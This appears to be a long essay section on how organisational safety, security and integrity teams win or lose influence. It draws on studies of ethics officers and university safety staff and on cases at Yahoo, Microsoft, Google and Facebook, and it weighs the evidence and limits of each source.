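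MacLean, Litzky and Holderness provide some support in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, a later survey of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where firms had decoupled their ethics programmes, employees saw the programmes as less legitimate, were more cynical about the organisation, and were more likely to feel that it had broken its unwritten promises to them. Decoupling was also associated with more unethical behaviour. But cynical employees may be more likely both to call a programme a façade and to break its rules, so the survey cannot establish whether the decoupling or the cynicism came first.

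### What officers believe works

None of the 21 officers in Kuiper's study believed that any single measure would prevent misconduct. Nineteen mentioned the organisation's culture, and 18 mentioned employees' knowledge of the rules. Eighteen wanted to be able to impose sanctions, such as warnings or dismissal, but none thought a firm should start with them.

Privacy makes sanctions harder to use well. One officer described firing people for inappropriate behaviour without being able to tell their colleagues why. The colleagues could get the impression that at this organisation "You can simply just disappear". Five officers warned that sanctions could backfire, especially if they seemed too harsh or were unexplained. Officers may therefore seem like zealots partly because they are not allowed to give the reasons for some punishments.

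Kuiper compared the officers' views with published research. Researchers had studied most of the measures the officers named, but the officers said little about how each one would change behaviour. Only one officer mentioned that leaders might also set a bad example.

Research offers limited evidence that compliance programmes work. Kuiper cites a study of 108 large corporations that found no evidence that the programmes reduced legal violations, and a study of 999 Australian firms that found most parts of such programmes ineffective. A review by Coglianese and Nash was more favourable, but the improvements it found were small. Another study found that the effects of ethics training faded after two years. Employees therefore have reason to doubt that the annual course achieves much, though training seems to be more effective face to face and when people discuss cases instead of listening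 to a lecture.

Interviews with officers are good evidence of what officers believe and how they experience the job, but much weaker evidence of what their colleagues think. An officer may believe that a product manager feels morally threatened by her when he just thinks her form is badly designed. An officer's account cannot establish that a tactic worked, because colleagues may become friendlier without changing what they do. Interviews may also miss officers who left the profession after their tactics failed badly.

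Agreement among the officers doesn't solve this problem, because they may have learned their views from one another. Kuiper found many of the 21 through other participants, and several belonged to networks in which compliance officers share advice. Kuiper also acknowledges that some research on compliance programmes relies on information from compliance officers, so that research isn't an entirely independent check on what they say.

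### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of safety staff at a large American research university that Huising calls Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones, such as viruses and toxins. Huising observed both groups five days a week for four months, then several days a month for 22 months, and conducted 61 formal interviews.

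Her comparison covers 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so the two groups dealt with the same researchers. They also had similar qualifications, legal duties and formal powers. The main difference was how much of the menial work each group did.

The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, helped scientists obtain licences, and visited each laboratory for annual training and inspections. They left other tasks, including waste collection and equipment checks, to contractors, the facilities department or the laboratories themselves. The radiation staff did the same expert work but also delivered supplies, collected waste, cleaned up spills and tested floors and sinks for contamination. They inspected each laboratory at least every two weeks. Huising calls these menial tasks "scut work", a term from hospitals.

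The difference became important after government inspectors visited Eastern in 1999 and criticised its lack of a clear system for managing compliance. The university hired managers and coordinators to create one, which gave researchers somewhere to take their complaints. Huising recorded seven complaints about the radiation group's rules and practices, and the group settled all seven within the laboratories. Only two of the 13 complaints about the biosafety group ended there. Managers dealt with the other 11, made the biosafety officers write down their procedures, and used these to transfer much of the oversight to the academic departments. They also gave the radiation group responsibility for disposing of biologically contaminated needles and glass, along with extra staff and money.

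Most of the facts used to compare safety teams in earlier cases were the same for both groups.

| Fact to record | Radiation group | Biosafety group |
|---|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | Largely ran itself and reported to the provost once a year; later came under a safety manager | The same |
| What it could stop | Use of radioactive materials without a licence from a committee that its chief led | Use of biological materials without a licence from a committee that its chief led |
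| Who controlled its resources | The university administration, with money from the departments | The same |
| How colleagues described it | A "nuisance" and a "pain in the ass" | Known for a "shotgun blast" of instructions |
| What happened to one specific warning | Its rule that laboratory doors must stay closed remained in force | Coordinators had its rule on closed doors abolished |

Researchers disliked the door rule whichever group enforced it. They often carried chemicals and glassware between rooms, and one complained of closing the doors about 40 times a day. When a member of the radiation staff found a door open, he listened to the complaints, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and asked the researchers to follow it anyway. His sympathy was believable because he had to open the same doors with his hands full. Over the next two days he looked in and waved.

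The biosafety officers reprimanded laboratories for leaving doors open at the annual inspection, and did not know how unpopular the closed-door rule was. Researchers complained to their departments' coordinators, who asked which regulation required it. The officers admitted that none did and that they had relied on their professional judgement. The university then replaced every sign that stated the rule. The radiation staff never had to defend the legal basis of their own rule, because nobody took a complaint about it to a manager.

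The radiation staff learned from frequent visits which laboratories were careless and which were under pressure. One of them watched for tension among researchers who were close to publishing, because that was when they made mistakes. He could then visit more often, before an accident happened.

The staff could also correct mistakes in private. One staff member found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, a serious hazard. The researcher responsible blamed the training. He listened and arranged for the whole laboratory to be retrained within a week, but told her to fix the mistake herself, and she apologised. When the biosafety officers found similar problems, they recorded them in a formal inspection, which angered researchers who did not understand the disposal rules.

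Favours also gave researchers a reason to cooperate. At one meeting about moving several laboratories, people discussed the chemical and biological materials for 70 minutes and learned that they would have to hire expensive contractors. A member of the radiation staff then said he could deal with his part in five minutes. His group would pack and move everything if the researchers stopped using radioactive material two days beforehand. A faculty member later thanked him for being the only one who "ever sticks up for us".

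The biosafety officers also tried to build good relationships with researchers by reading their publications and asking about their work. They wanted to relate to the researchers "as peers", but Huising saw that the researchers did not regard them that way and that the officers seemed unaware of this. If she had only interviewed the officers, she might have concluded that the relationship was good.

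The difference may have other causes. The radiation staff could use a Geiger counter to show a researcher that a container was contaminated, which is harder to do with a virus. Huising thought the known risks of the two kinds of material were similar, and noted that safety groups at other universities divide their work in various ways, but she compared only two groups at one university. The researchers there also had higher status than the safety staff, as product engineers often do in a technology firm. Safety staff who outrank the people they oversee may not need to do menial work to win cooperation.

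The study also does not show that menial work made the laboratories safer. Before the reform, the groups' different approaches had produced no difference in recorded accidents or failures. Huising's evidence is about which groups kept control over their own work and the cooperation of researchers.

### The cost of being helpful

The most obvious drawback is the time this takes. Visiting each of the 71 shared laboratories every two weeks requires about 1,850 visits a year, compared with 71 if each laboratory is inspected annually. At Eastern, one of the people who lay under benches to check sink traps had a PhD in nuclear medicine. A firm could reasonably ask whether it wants highly trained specialists to spend their days collecting waste.

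The radiation staff also gave up some of the respect that professionals expect. They wore work clothes and carried tools, and researchers made jokes about them when they left. A faculty member once introduced one of them to a laboratory by saying he was there "to tell you about some bullshit". Some researchers became friendlier with time, but new ones kept arriving.

A helpful safety team can also turn into a service desk. The radiation staff moved a professor's refrigerators and changed exhaust filters, which had little to do with radiation. A security team that fixed every engineer's computer would be popular too, but it would have less time to look for flaws and might hesitate to annoy the people it served. The radiation staff seem to have avoided this by asking for something in return, such as the two days without radioactive material. They also kept enforcing rules that researchers hated.

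Settling problems privately protects the researcher's reputation and the safety team's independence, but it also makes a pattern across laboratories harder for anyone else to see. One of the radiation staff explained that if you fix a problem on the spot, "there is no record" and nobody outside the laboratory knows about it. NASA's quality staff at Marshall missed a trend in data they already had, whereas at Eastern much of what the radiation staff knew about each laboratory existed only in conversation, and managers never heard about the contaminated needle. The government inspectors had a similar worry in 1999. They found no major violations, but they could not tell whether that would last because nobody had written down how the university achieved it.

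## Security and reliability teams at Yahoo, Microsoft and Google

Yahoo's managers, unlike Eastern's, heard when their safety staff found a serious problem. In December 2014 the company's security chief told senior managers and lawyers that hackers had stolen the data of hundreds of millions of users, according to *In the Matter of Altaba Inc., f/d/b/a Yahoo! Inc* (2018), an order by the SEC, the US regulator of listed companies. Yahoo notified 26 of those users and kept the theft from the public for nearly two years. Microsoft tried to give such warnings more force through an order from its founder, and Google through a rule that stops launches.

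### The Paranoids

People at Yahoo called the security team "the Paranoids". In *Defending Against Hackers Took a Back Seat at Yahoo, Insiders Say*, a New York Times report by Perlroth and Goel (2016), half a dozen anonymous current and former employees described frequent clashes over the cost of security. Other managers often overrode the team because they feared that extra protection would inconvenience users and drive them away.

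Chinese military hackers broke into both Yahoo and Google around 2010. Google hired hundreds of security engineers and adopted the internal motto "Never again". Yahoo never publicly admitted the attack and was slower to invest in security. Yahoo employees said Marissa Mayer, who became chief executive in mid-2012, put new products and a cleaner look for Yahoo Mail ahead of security. She later clashed over money for the security team with Alex Stamos, whom Yahoo hired as security chief in 2014. The employees said she also put off tools for detecting intruders in the systems that ran Yahoo's services.

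Mayer's team also refused an automatic reset of all passwords, which Perlroth and Goel call a standard step after a breach. A reset makes every user choose a new password, so stolen ones stop working. But it also gives users a reason to leave, and the employees said Yahoo's managers feared losing more of a shrinking e-mail audience. Yahoo would have seen those departures in its usage figures within days, but nobody could have counted the break-ins the reset prevented.

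Yahoo replied that when it believed a thief had obtained a password, it locked the account until the user chose a new one. The passwords stolen in 2014 were encrypted, so the company judged the risk of misuse low and only encouraged users to change them. Roberts (2016) reports in *Yahoo Security Head Discusses Worst Hack in History* that Bob Lord, Stamos's successor, said he "didn't understand" the claim about Mayer.

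Stamos lost at least one argument that he deserved to lose. He wanted end-to-end encryption for everything, which would have prevented even Yahoo from reading users' messages. Jeff Bonforte, who ran Yahoo's e-mail, resisted because the company needed to index messages to offer search and other services. He said he did not want to build an apartment block with "the biggest bars on every window". In refusing, Bonforte addressed the request itself and identified what users would lose.

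The nickname "Paranoids" is weak evidence of contempt for Yahoo's security team. Lord said he had joined Yahoo because of the team's reputation, and Apple, Facebook and Google kept hiring its members away. Security engineers at other companies respected the team but had no control over its budget.

### What Yahoo spent, and what it put off

Yahoo denied skimping on security. *Why Yahoo's Security Problems Are a Story of Too Little, Too Late* (Toh with Reuters, 2016) quotes the company's statement that it had invested more than $250 million in security since 2012. That is roughly 1% of its revenue over the period. Mayer told senators that Yahoo had about doubled its security staff, hired skilled hackers to attack its own systems, and paid outsiders more than $2 million for reporting flaws (*Prepared Statement of Marissa Mayer*, 2017). She argued that a hostile state could breach even the best-defended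 company.

Total spending does not show whether Yahoo fixed the flaws its security staff thought most urgent. Websites store passwords as hashes, strings of characters that a mathematical function computes from each password. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, which is faster when the function is weak. Yahoo used a weak function called MD5. In 2008 a US government-funded warning system issued advice that security professionals should consider MD5 broken. Yahoo started a project to replace it in the summer of 2013, and that August hackers stole the data of more than a billion accounts.

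Former security staff told Reuters that managers had sometimes turned down requests for stronger cryptography and other tools as too expensive, too complicated or too low a priority. One said that changes to the user database took a very long time because the team running it was understaffed. The employees also said these problems began before Mayer arrived. Falling revenue explains some of the problems, as Yahoo's revenue after payments to partner sites fell by 20% between 2014 and 2016. But MD5 had already been known to be weak for years, and an earlier member of the team said that security had sometimes been given lower priority even when the company was growing quickly.

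In 2015 Yahoo's security team, known as the Paranoids, found a hidden program scanning all incoming e-mail and thought Russian hackers had returned. Yahoo's e-mail engineers had installed it to comply with a secret order from a US intelligence agency, and the security team had been left out of the decision. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, and some of his staff left soon afterwards.

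### A warning that reached the lawyers

Two official accounts describe what happened to the December 2014 warning. By then, according to the SEC, Yahoo's security team had concluded that Russian hackers had copied the personal data of at least 108 million users and probably the whole user database. The security chief told senior managers and lawyers that the theft had taken place.

Yahoo's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in March 2017, describes an investigation by a committee of its board. The committee agreed that the security team knew about the stolen files, but found it unclear how much anyone outside the team had been told or had understood. It found that some executives had failed to grasp or investigate what the team knew. It did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed information.

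Neither account is neutral. Yahoo faced about 43 consumer lawsuits when it published the committee's findings, so it had reason to prefer a misunderstanding to a cover-up as the explanation. The SEC's findings come from a settlement in which Yahoo neither admitted nor denied them. But the committee itself found that the lawyers had enough information to look further and did not. Yahoo partly acted on the warning by telling the police and adding security measures, but it did not take the more expensive step of telling everyone else.

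Yahoo's new security chief repeated the warning in June 2016. He concluded that hackers had probably stolen the entire database, and he told at least one senior manager. Yahoo was then negotiating to sell its main business to Verizon, a telephone company, and gave it a list of four minor breaches.

Yahoo disclosed the 2014 theft in September 2016 and the 2013 theft that December, when it also made affected users change their passwords. In October 2017, under Verizon, it raised its count of accounts affected by the 2013 theft to all three billion. Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million, and the SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty. Yahoo's board withheld Mayer's 2016 bonus, the general counsel resigned without severance pay, and the board ordered new procedures to bring serious incidents to its attention. Those procedures help when a warning fails to reach senior leaders, but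 they help less when an executive understands a request and rejects it, as Mayer's team did with the password reset.

### "It's scary, it's confusing, it's dull"

Could the Paranoids have made their case better? Some security staff, called security advocates, specialise in persuading others to adopt safer practices. Haney and Lutters (2018) interviewed 28 of them for *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*. The title comes from one advocate's description of how other people see security.

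The advocates had an answer to each complaint. To address fear, they were honest about the risk and then told listeners what they could do about it. To reduce confusion, they translated technical terms and gave practical recommendations instead of general principles. They tried to relieve boredom with rewards, stories about real people and visible enthusiasm. All of this depended on trust, which they earned by knowing the technology and not making people feel stupid.

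Some of them criticized their own profession. In Haney's 2019 slides on the study, one calls security a "fear-mongering industry". Another says that people follow much security advice because everyone else does, without knowing why, which is how safety clutter begins. A third admits to manipulating people but sees nothing wrong with it if it is for their own good. Colleagues who sensed that attitude would have some reason to use the word "zealot".

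Haney and Lutters asked the advocates what they did but did not measure whether it worked. The advice is also better suited to people who don't understand the risk than to people who understand it but have other priorities. An engineer who finds encryption confusing may benefit from a clearer explanation, but Bonforte already understood what Stamos wanted.

Senior managers may be less able than engineers to judge what security teams tell them. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) draws on interviews with 15 security chiefs and six other senior leaders, mostly at multinationals in Britain, and compares the security chief to a soothsayer. An executive who cannot follow the reasoning behind a prediction has to decide whether to trust the person making it. This makes the committee's doubt about what Yahoo's executives had understood more plausible.

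### Tickets instead of conversations

Newer studies suggest that software developers and security experts rarely talk directly. *Relationship Status* (2025) reports interviews with 14 developers and 13 security experts who worked with Scrum, a method in which small teams plan and deliver software in short cycles. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, *The complicated relationship between developers and security experts in Scrum*, security experts wrote guidelines, automated scanners sent developers alerts, and managers or architects passed messages between the two groups. The groups usually contacted each other directly only when neither could solve a problem alone.

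Developers saw the experts as distant authorities who would not compromise, while the experts thought developers withheld information and undervalued their work. Both had grounds for complaint. An expert might report a flaw that looked simple to fix but would take weeks of unplanned work. Developers waited a long time for answers because there were too few experts, some of whom were close to burning out.

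*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of published studies, reports that security experts struggle to get developers to act on tickets, and that developers receive advice too late or with too little context to use. Suppose a scanner finds an outdated component in a shopping site and opens a ticket marked "critical". The developer cannot tell whether an attacker could reach the component, and she has 40 other tickets, many of them false alarms, so she leaves it. The security expert sees a critical flaw that a developer has ignored for a month. If the two had talked, they might have found out that the component handles payments, or that nothing uses it.

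Contact of this sort does little to improve the security team's reputation. Security specialists interviewed for *DASP* (2022) said that most developers saw them as bearers of bad news. The same study found that developers were willing to adopt security practices if they could shadow the specialists and watch them handle real flaws. The radiation staff at Eastern had similarly won cooperation by being present.

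Some firms appoint a "security champion", a developer who looks after security within their team. This is a cheap form of embedded safety team, but it can fail when champions lack support. *Security Champions Without Support*, a case study of five development teams at a large e-commerce company, examines this problem. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) thought that leaders could set expectations, but that new practices lasted only where developers had support and believed security was worthwhile. More than twenty years earlier, Microsoft had tested whether leaders could set such expectations.

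### Microsoft stops work on Windows

By 2001 Microsoft's software had a bad reputation for security, and several computer viruses spread through it that year. In December Michael Howard, co-author of a Microsoft book on writing secure code, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's founder and chief software architect. He gave Gates the book, and Gates wrote the following Monday to say he had loved it. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Craig Mundie, a senior executive, had been developing a wider plan, which Gates adopted.

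On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He called "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told staff that when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". His reasons were commercial as well as moral. Microsoft was betting on its new .NET platform, and he warned that people would not use it unless they trusted it. The Register noted the commercial motive and suspected a public relations exercise.

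There was reason to be suspicious of Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, though he thought it more likely to succeed because it came from senior leadership. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out that progress towards trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on performance goals or feature lists.

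But Microsoft did give up development time for security. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, a slide citing the New York Times, the company planned to stop 7,000 programmers' development work for February to train them in security. Gates told customers a year later that 8,500 Windows engineers had stopped for ten weeks, during which they also searched existing code for flaws. By April 2002 the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) was warning that the initiative might delay the company's next products. Microsoft's willingness to risk delaying Windows is strong evidence that it was not placating its security staff.

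Stopping work also made the people who had written Windows responsible for finding its flaws. They spent ten weeks looking, and no reviewer had to persuade them to make time.

### The review at the end

Because it could not halt development every year, Microsoft turned what it had learned into permanent rules in 2004 and called them the Security Development Lifecycle. Under these rules, developers take security training. When they design a product, they do threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They write the code with approved tools and avoid functions known to be dangerous. They then test the product by attacking it, and prepare a plan for flaws that outsiders find later.

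Before release, a security adviser from outside the product team does a final security review. The adviser checks that the team did the earlier work and looks at every security bug it chose not to fix. A product can pass, or pass on the condition that the team fix certain problems in the next version. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the adviser withholds approval and the product cannot ship unless senior executives decide otherwise.

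The adviser can stop a launch, but not permanently, and an executive who overrules the adviser has to put their name to the decision. At Yahoo, by contrast, a manager could reject a request for stronger cryptography simply by ranking it below something else. The earlier stages also keep the review from surprising a team, because one that did its threat modelling a year ago has already heard most of the objections.

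Microsoft later reported fewer serious flaws in Windows Server 2003 than in its predecessor over the same length of time after release. Security tools and attackers also changed in those years, so the Lifecycle may not explain the whole improvement. Other firms copied the Lifecycle. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former member of Microsoft's security response team credited the memo with transforming the company.

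In 2014 Microsoft stopped running Trustworthy Computing as a separate group and moved its staff into the cloud business and the legal department. The security staff in the cloud business now reported to managers whose main task was to catch up with Amazon.

### Andrew Harris and the forged logins

Two years later a Microsoft engineer named Andrew Harris found a weakness in how customers logged in to that cloud. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published his account in a June 2024 investigation. Many customers' own servers ran a Microsoft program that checked an employee's password once and then issued a digital token, which the cloud accepted as proof of identity. Harris realised that an intruder who took control of such a server could forge tokens, enter the cloud as anyone in the organisation, and leave almost no trace.

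Harris reported the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides whether a problem counts as a vulnerability. The centre decided it did not, because an attacker would first need control of the customer's server. Harris thought this missed the point, since breaking into one office server now exposed everything the customer kept in the cloud.

Harris then went to the product's managers and proposed that, as a stopgap, Microsoft tell customers to turn off the feature that spared employees a second login. By his account, the managers objected that a public warning would alert hackers, that logging in twice would annoy users, and that the news could hurt Microsoft as the US government was about to spend heavily on cloud computing. He said nobody would agree to a quick fix, although everyone thought the problem was serious. He warned some customers himself, and the New York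 Police Department promptly turned the feature off.

Harris left in August 2020. That December, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had got into US government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The hackers had then forged tokens in some of the networks, as Harris had feared.

Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that several reviews of the issue had agreed with the industry's view. This defense has some merit. The security firm CyberArk published the same technique in 2017 and, for the same reason, did not call it a vulnerability either. ProPublica's story also relies heavily on Harris, who by then worked for a competitor, although former colleagues supported parts of it.

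The response centre probably refused after careful thought, since it applied a definition that other experts shared. The refusal to warn customers is harder to defend, because they were the ones at risk and could have decided for themselves whether a second login was worth the trouble, as the police department did. Yahoo's managers had likewise spared users a small inconvenience by leaving them with a risk they did not know about.

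### Microsoft ties pay to security

In 2023 a Chinese group broke into the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major attacks for the US government, concluded in April 2024 that the attack "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The board quoted Gates's memo and found that the company had drifted away from it.

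The hackers had used a stolen digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when a replacement went wrong and caused a large cloud outage, and the company stopped replacing them. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the 2016 key.

Such relapses seem to be common. *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (2025) surveyed 863 developers about what happened after a breach in their organisation's code. The title is evidently one developer's answer. In almost half of cases, security did not improve or improved only briefly. By that standard, the effect of Gates's memo lasted unusually long.

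Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that the company took responsibility for every issue in the board's report. Microsoft had started a programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, which was the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

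This time, Microsoft tied pay to security. It made security a factor in every employee's performance review. For its most senior executives, security now determines one-third of the bonus for individual performance. Nadella also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got.

This gives a product manager's superiors a reason to ask about security at promotion time, but the amounts are modest. Nadella's total pay that year was still about $79 million, 63% more than the year before. Most of it was in shares, so a security failure that doesn't lower the share price costs an executive little. The reviews may also reward safety work, such as completing training courses, whether or not it makes anything safer.

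Microsoft reported in April 2025 that the initiative had occupied the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete, and that 11 more had made significant progress. Three months later hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents, after the company's first fix for a flaw proved incomplete. One attack does not show that the initiative failed, because a company of Microsoft's size will always have some flaws. But the US government had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, the outside body best placed to judge the initiative, in January 2025.

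### Google's allowance for failure

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have long disagreed with its product developers about launches. Managers reward developers for launching new things, but changes cause most outages. In many firms the two sides negotiate each launch, and the result depends on who is more senior or more stubborn. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book Google's engineers published in 2016, describes how the company tried to replace this negotiation with a rule called an error budget.

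The rule is based on the idea that no service needs to work all the time. A user whose phone loses its signal several times a day will not notice the difference between a site that works 99.99% of the time and one that always works. Making the site perfectly reliable would cost a great deal and slow every launch, so the two teams can decide how much failure to accept.

1. The product team and the reliability engineers agree on a target, for example that the service will work 99.9% of the time over any 30 days.
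2. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may fail for 43.2 of them.
3. An automatic monitoring system measures the failures and subtracts them from the budget.
4. While some of the budget is left, developers can launch what they like. When it is gone, launches stop until the service is back within its target, and developers work on reliability instead.

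If a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes, it uses 69% of the budget and leaves 13.2 minutes. The developers can still launch, but another 15-minute outage would freeze launches, so they have a good reason to test the next update more carefully. After 30 days without more downtime, the first outage drops out of the calculation and the budget is full again.

A sample policy in a second Google book, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), allows urgent repairs and security fixes during a freeze. It requires a written review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. If the teams disagree about the numbers or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

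Teams agree on the reliability target before anyone knows which launch it will stop. A product manager who accepts a target of 99.9% in January is thinking about what users need. By June, when her own launch is at stake, the only question is whether the service has been down for more than 43.2 minutes, which the monitoring system measures. The engineer can tell her to wait without accusing her of carelessness or predicting a disaster, so he cannot get a reputation for predicting too many disasters.

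Reliability engineers also give up the power to block a launch just because it makes them nervous while a service has error budget left. Google even treats too much reliability as a fault, which makes it hard to call these engineers zealots. Other teams had come to depend on an internal service called Chubby as if it never failed, so its engineers began shutting it down on purpose in any quarter when it had exceeded its reliability target by too much.

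Developers also begin to police one another. If three teams share a service and one uses up the error budget with a sloppy release, the other two cannot launch, and they will complain to that team rather than to the reliability engineers.

Product and reliability teams can still disagree to some extent about the target. A 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes of downtime in 30 days, so a half-hour outage would use up nearly seven months of the error budget. A product team that wants to launch freely has reason to argue for a lower target than users would choose. A senior executive can also always suspend the rule for an important launch, and the error budget is then a formal policy that the company doesn't follow in practice, as can happen with any policy.

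The same five facts as before can be set side by side for the three firms.

| Fact to record | Yahoo, 2014–16 | Microsoft, Harris's warning | Google's error budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | The security chief, whose reports went to senior managers and lawyers | Harris worked outside the group that owned the product | Managers separate from the product teams |
| What it could stop | It could not order a password reset | Nothing; the response centre decided what counted as a vulnerability | Launches, once the budget is spent |
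| Who controlled its resources | Mayer, according to employees | Product managers, who would have had to pay for the repair | Google's management |
| How colleagues described it | "The Paranoids" | They agreed the problem was serious, according to Harris | As the other side in an old quarrel over launches |
| What happened to one specific warning | Yahoo told 26 users about a theft that affected hundreds of millions | Microsoft had not fixed the weakness when Russian hackers used it | A spent budget brings a freeze that both teams accepted in advance |

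### When there is nothing to count

An error budget works because a large service fails some of its users every day. The monitoring system always has something to measure, and the budget runs down before anything terrible happens. A massive data theft isn't preceded by daily small failures that a team can measure, so there is no budget to run down before it happens.

A firm might set a budget for such thefts of one every twenty years. If its developers then cut corners and the true rate rises to one every five years, the chance of a year without a theft falls from 95% to 80%. In either case, the budget will most likely look untouched in any given year, and launches will continue. When a theft does occur, it puts the firm decades over budget, and freezing launches will not bring the data back. Launch reviews at AI companies have the same difficulty with the most serious harms they look for.

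Some disasters also don't count as failures under an uptime budget. Yahoo's services kept running while hackers copied its user database, so the theft would not have used any of the budget. Measuring reliability alone can even make security worse. When Microsoft stopped replacing its old keys, it removed a cause of outages, so its measured uptime would have improved.

A firm can instead count something that happens more often and makes a disaster more likely. It could agree that developers will fix every serious known flaw within 30 days, and that launches stop if more than five fixes are overdue. This count would change every week and would have revealed some of the failures described here. Yahoo was five years overdue in replacing MD5 when it began to do so, and Microsoft's key was long overdue for retirement. But people may game the count by closing easy tickets first or labeling serious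 flaws as minor.

It would not have caught the weakness that Harris found, because Microsoft had decided that the weakness was not a vulnerability and so would never have put it on the list. Someone has to decide what goes on such a list before anything can be counted, much as someone at NASA had to decide whether a foam strike was an anomaly. A firm that wants Google's rule to help with rare disasters would need to give that decision to people who do not have a product to launch.

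## Facebook's integrity teams and Twitter's trust and safety staff

Facebook's safety staff could test a change to the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users scroll through, by trying it on a sample of users. They could then measure how much less misinformation those users saw and how much less they used Facebook. Executives therefore had a figure for how much a safety measure would reduce engagement, and they sometimes rejected a measure because of it.

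### Thirty points for a comment

After Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Facebook built up its integrity work, the company's term for efforts to reduce false, hateful and otherwise harmful content. By 2020 Guy Rosen, a vice president, oversaw an integrity division, and Samidh Chakrabarti led Civic Integrity, a unit of about 300 people that dealt with elections and politics. Integrity engineers and data scientists proposed changes to the product and tested them, much as any product team would.

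Facebook often answered criticism by citing its staffing and spending. In a 2021 memo to employees, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company said it had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent $13 billion on this work since 2016, roughly 4% of its revenue. These figures are good evidence that Facebook took enforcing its rules seriously, but weaker evidence about how it ranked posts in the News Feed, because integrity staff there had to compete with growth goals.

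Product teams had growth targets. Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry, told a Senate hearing in 2021 that these included the number of visits to Facebook and growth in weekly users. According to a senator's question printed with Meta's written replies (2021), he also said that Facebook had briefly tried goals based on social impact, then dropped them.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the News Feed a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Hagey and Horwitz (2021) use internal documents to describe its effects in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook had research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people. Comments and reshares had also been falling, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

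Under the new points system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30. Leaving aside some multipliers, a wedding photo with 300 likes and ten significant comments would score 600. A post with 20 likes and 60 significant comments from people arguing would score 1,820, because the formula gave hostile comments the same points as friendly ones.

Publishers and politicians soon noticed the effects of the change. The head of BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic, complained that its most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists found misinformation and "toxicity" unusually common among reshared posts.

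Facebook gave up some of the time people spent on the site by making the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted it would. The company also argued that American polarisation began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media was popular. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that Facebook divided America, but it doesn't answer the data scientists' narrower finding about reshares.

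### The reshare proposal

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reached people through long chains of reshares. The integrity team later found a more precise target, a factor called downstream MSI, which promoted a post in the News Feed if the algorithm predicted that people further down the chain would comment on it or share it. Reducing this factor for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

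Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. According to her memo, he was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The refusal was considered, since the person with the power to decide heard the proposal and named the condition for accepting it. But an effective version could hardly have met that condition, because it would have stopped promoting posts for the comments and reshares they would attract, and MSI counted those. The shuttle engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing faced a similar problem, since they had to show that the damage was serious before they could look at it.

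An undated internal Facebook document recommended extending the narrower fix to all content because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk. The plan was to judge the extension by its effect on misinformation, but also on "core growth metrics".

In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's request, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of using engagement measures for such topics outweighed the benefits.

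### "Bad for the world"

In another project, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what the team did next.

1. It trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the News Feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often.
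2. It then moved a larger set of posts down, but less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell.

Facebook approved the second version. Published accounts don't give the size of the drop in sessions, so outsiders can't judge whether the company refused a large benefit to avoid a trivial loss.

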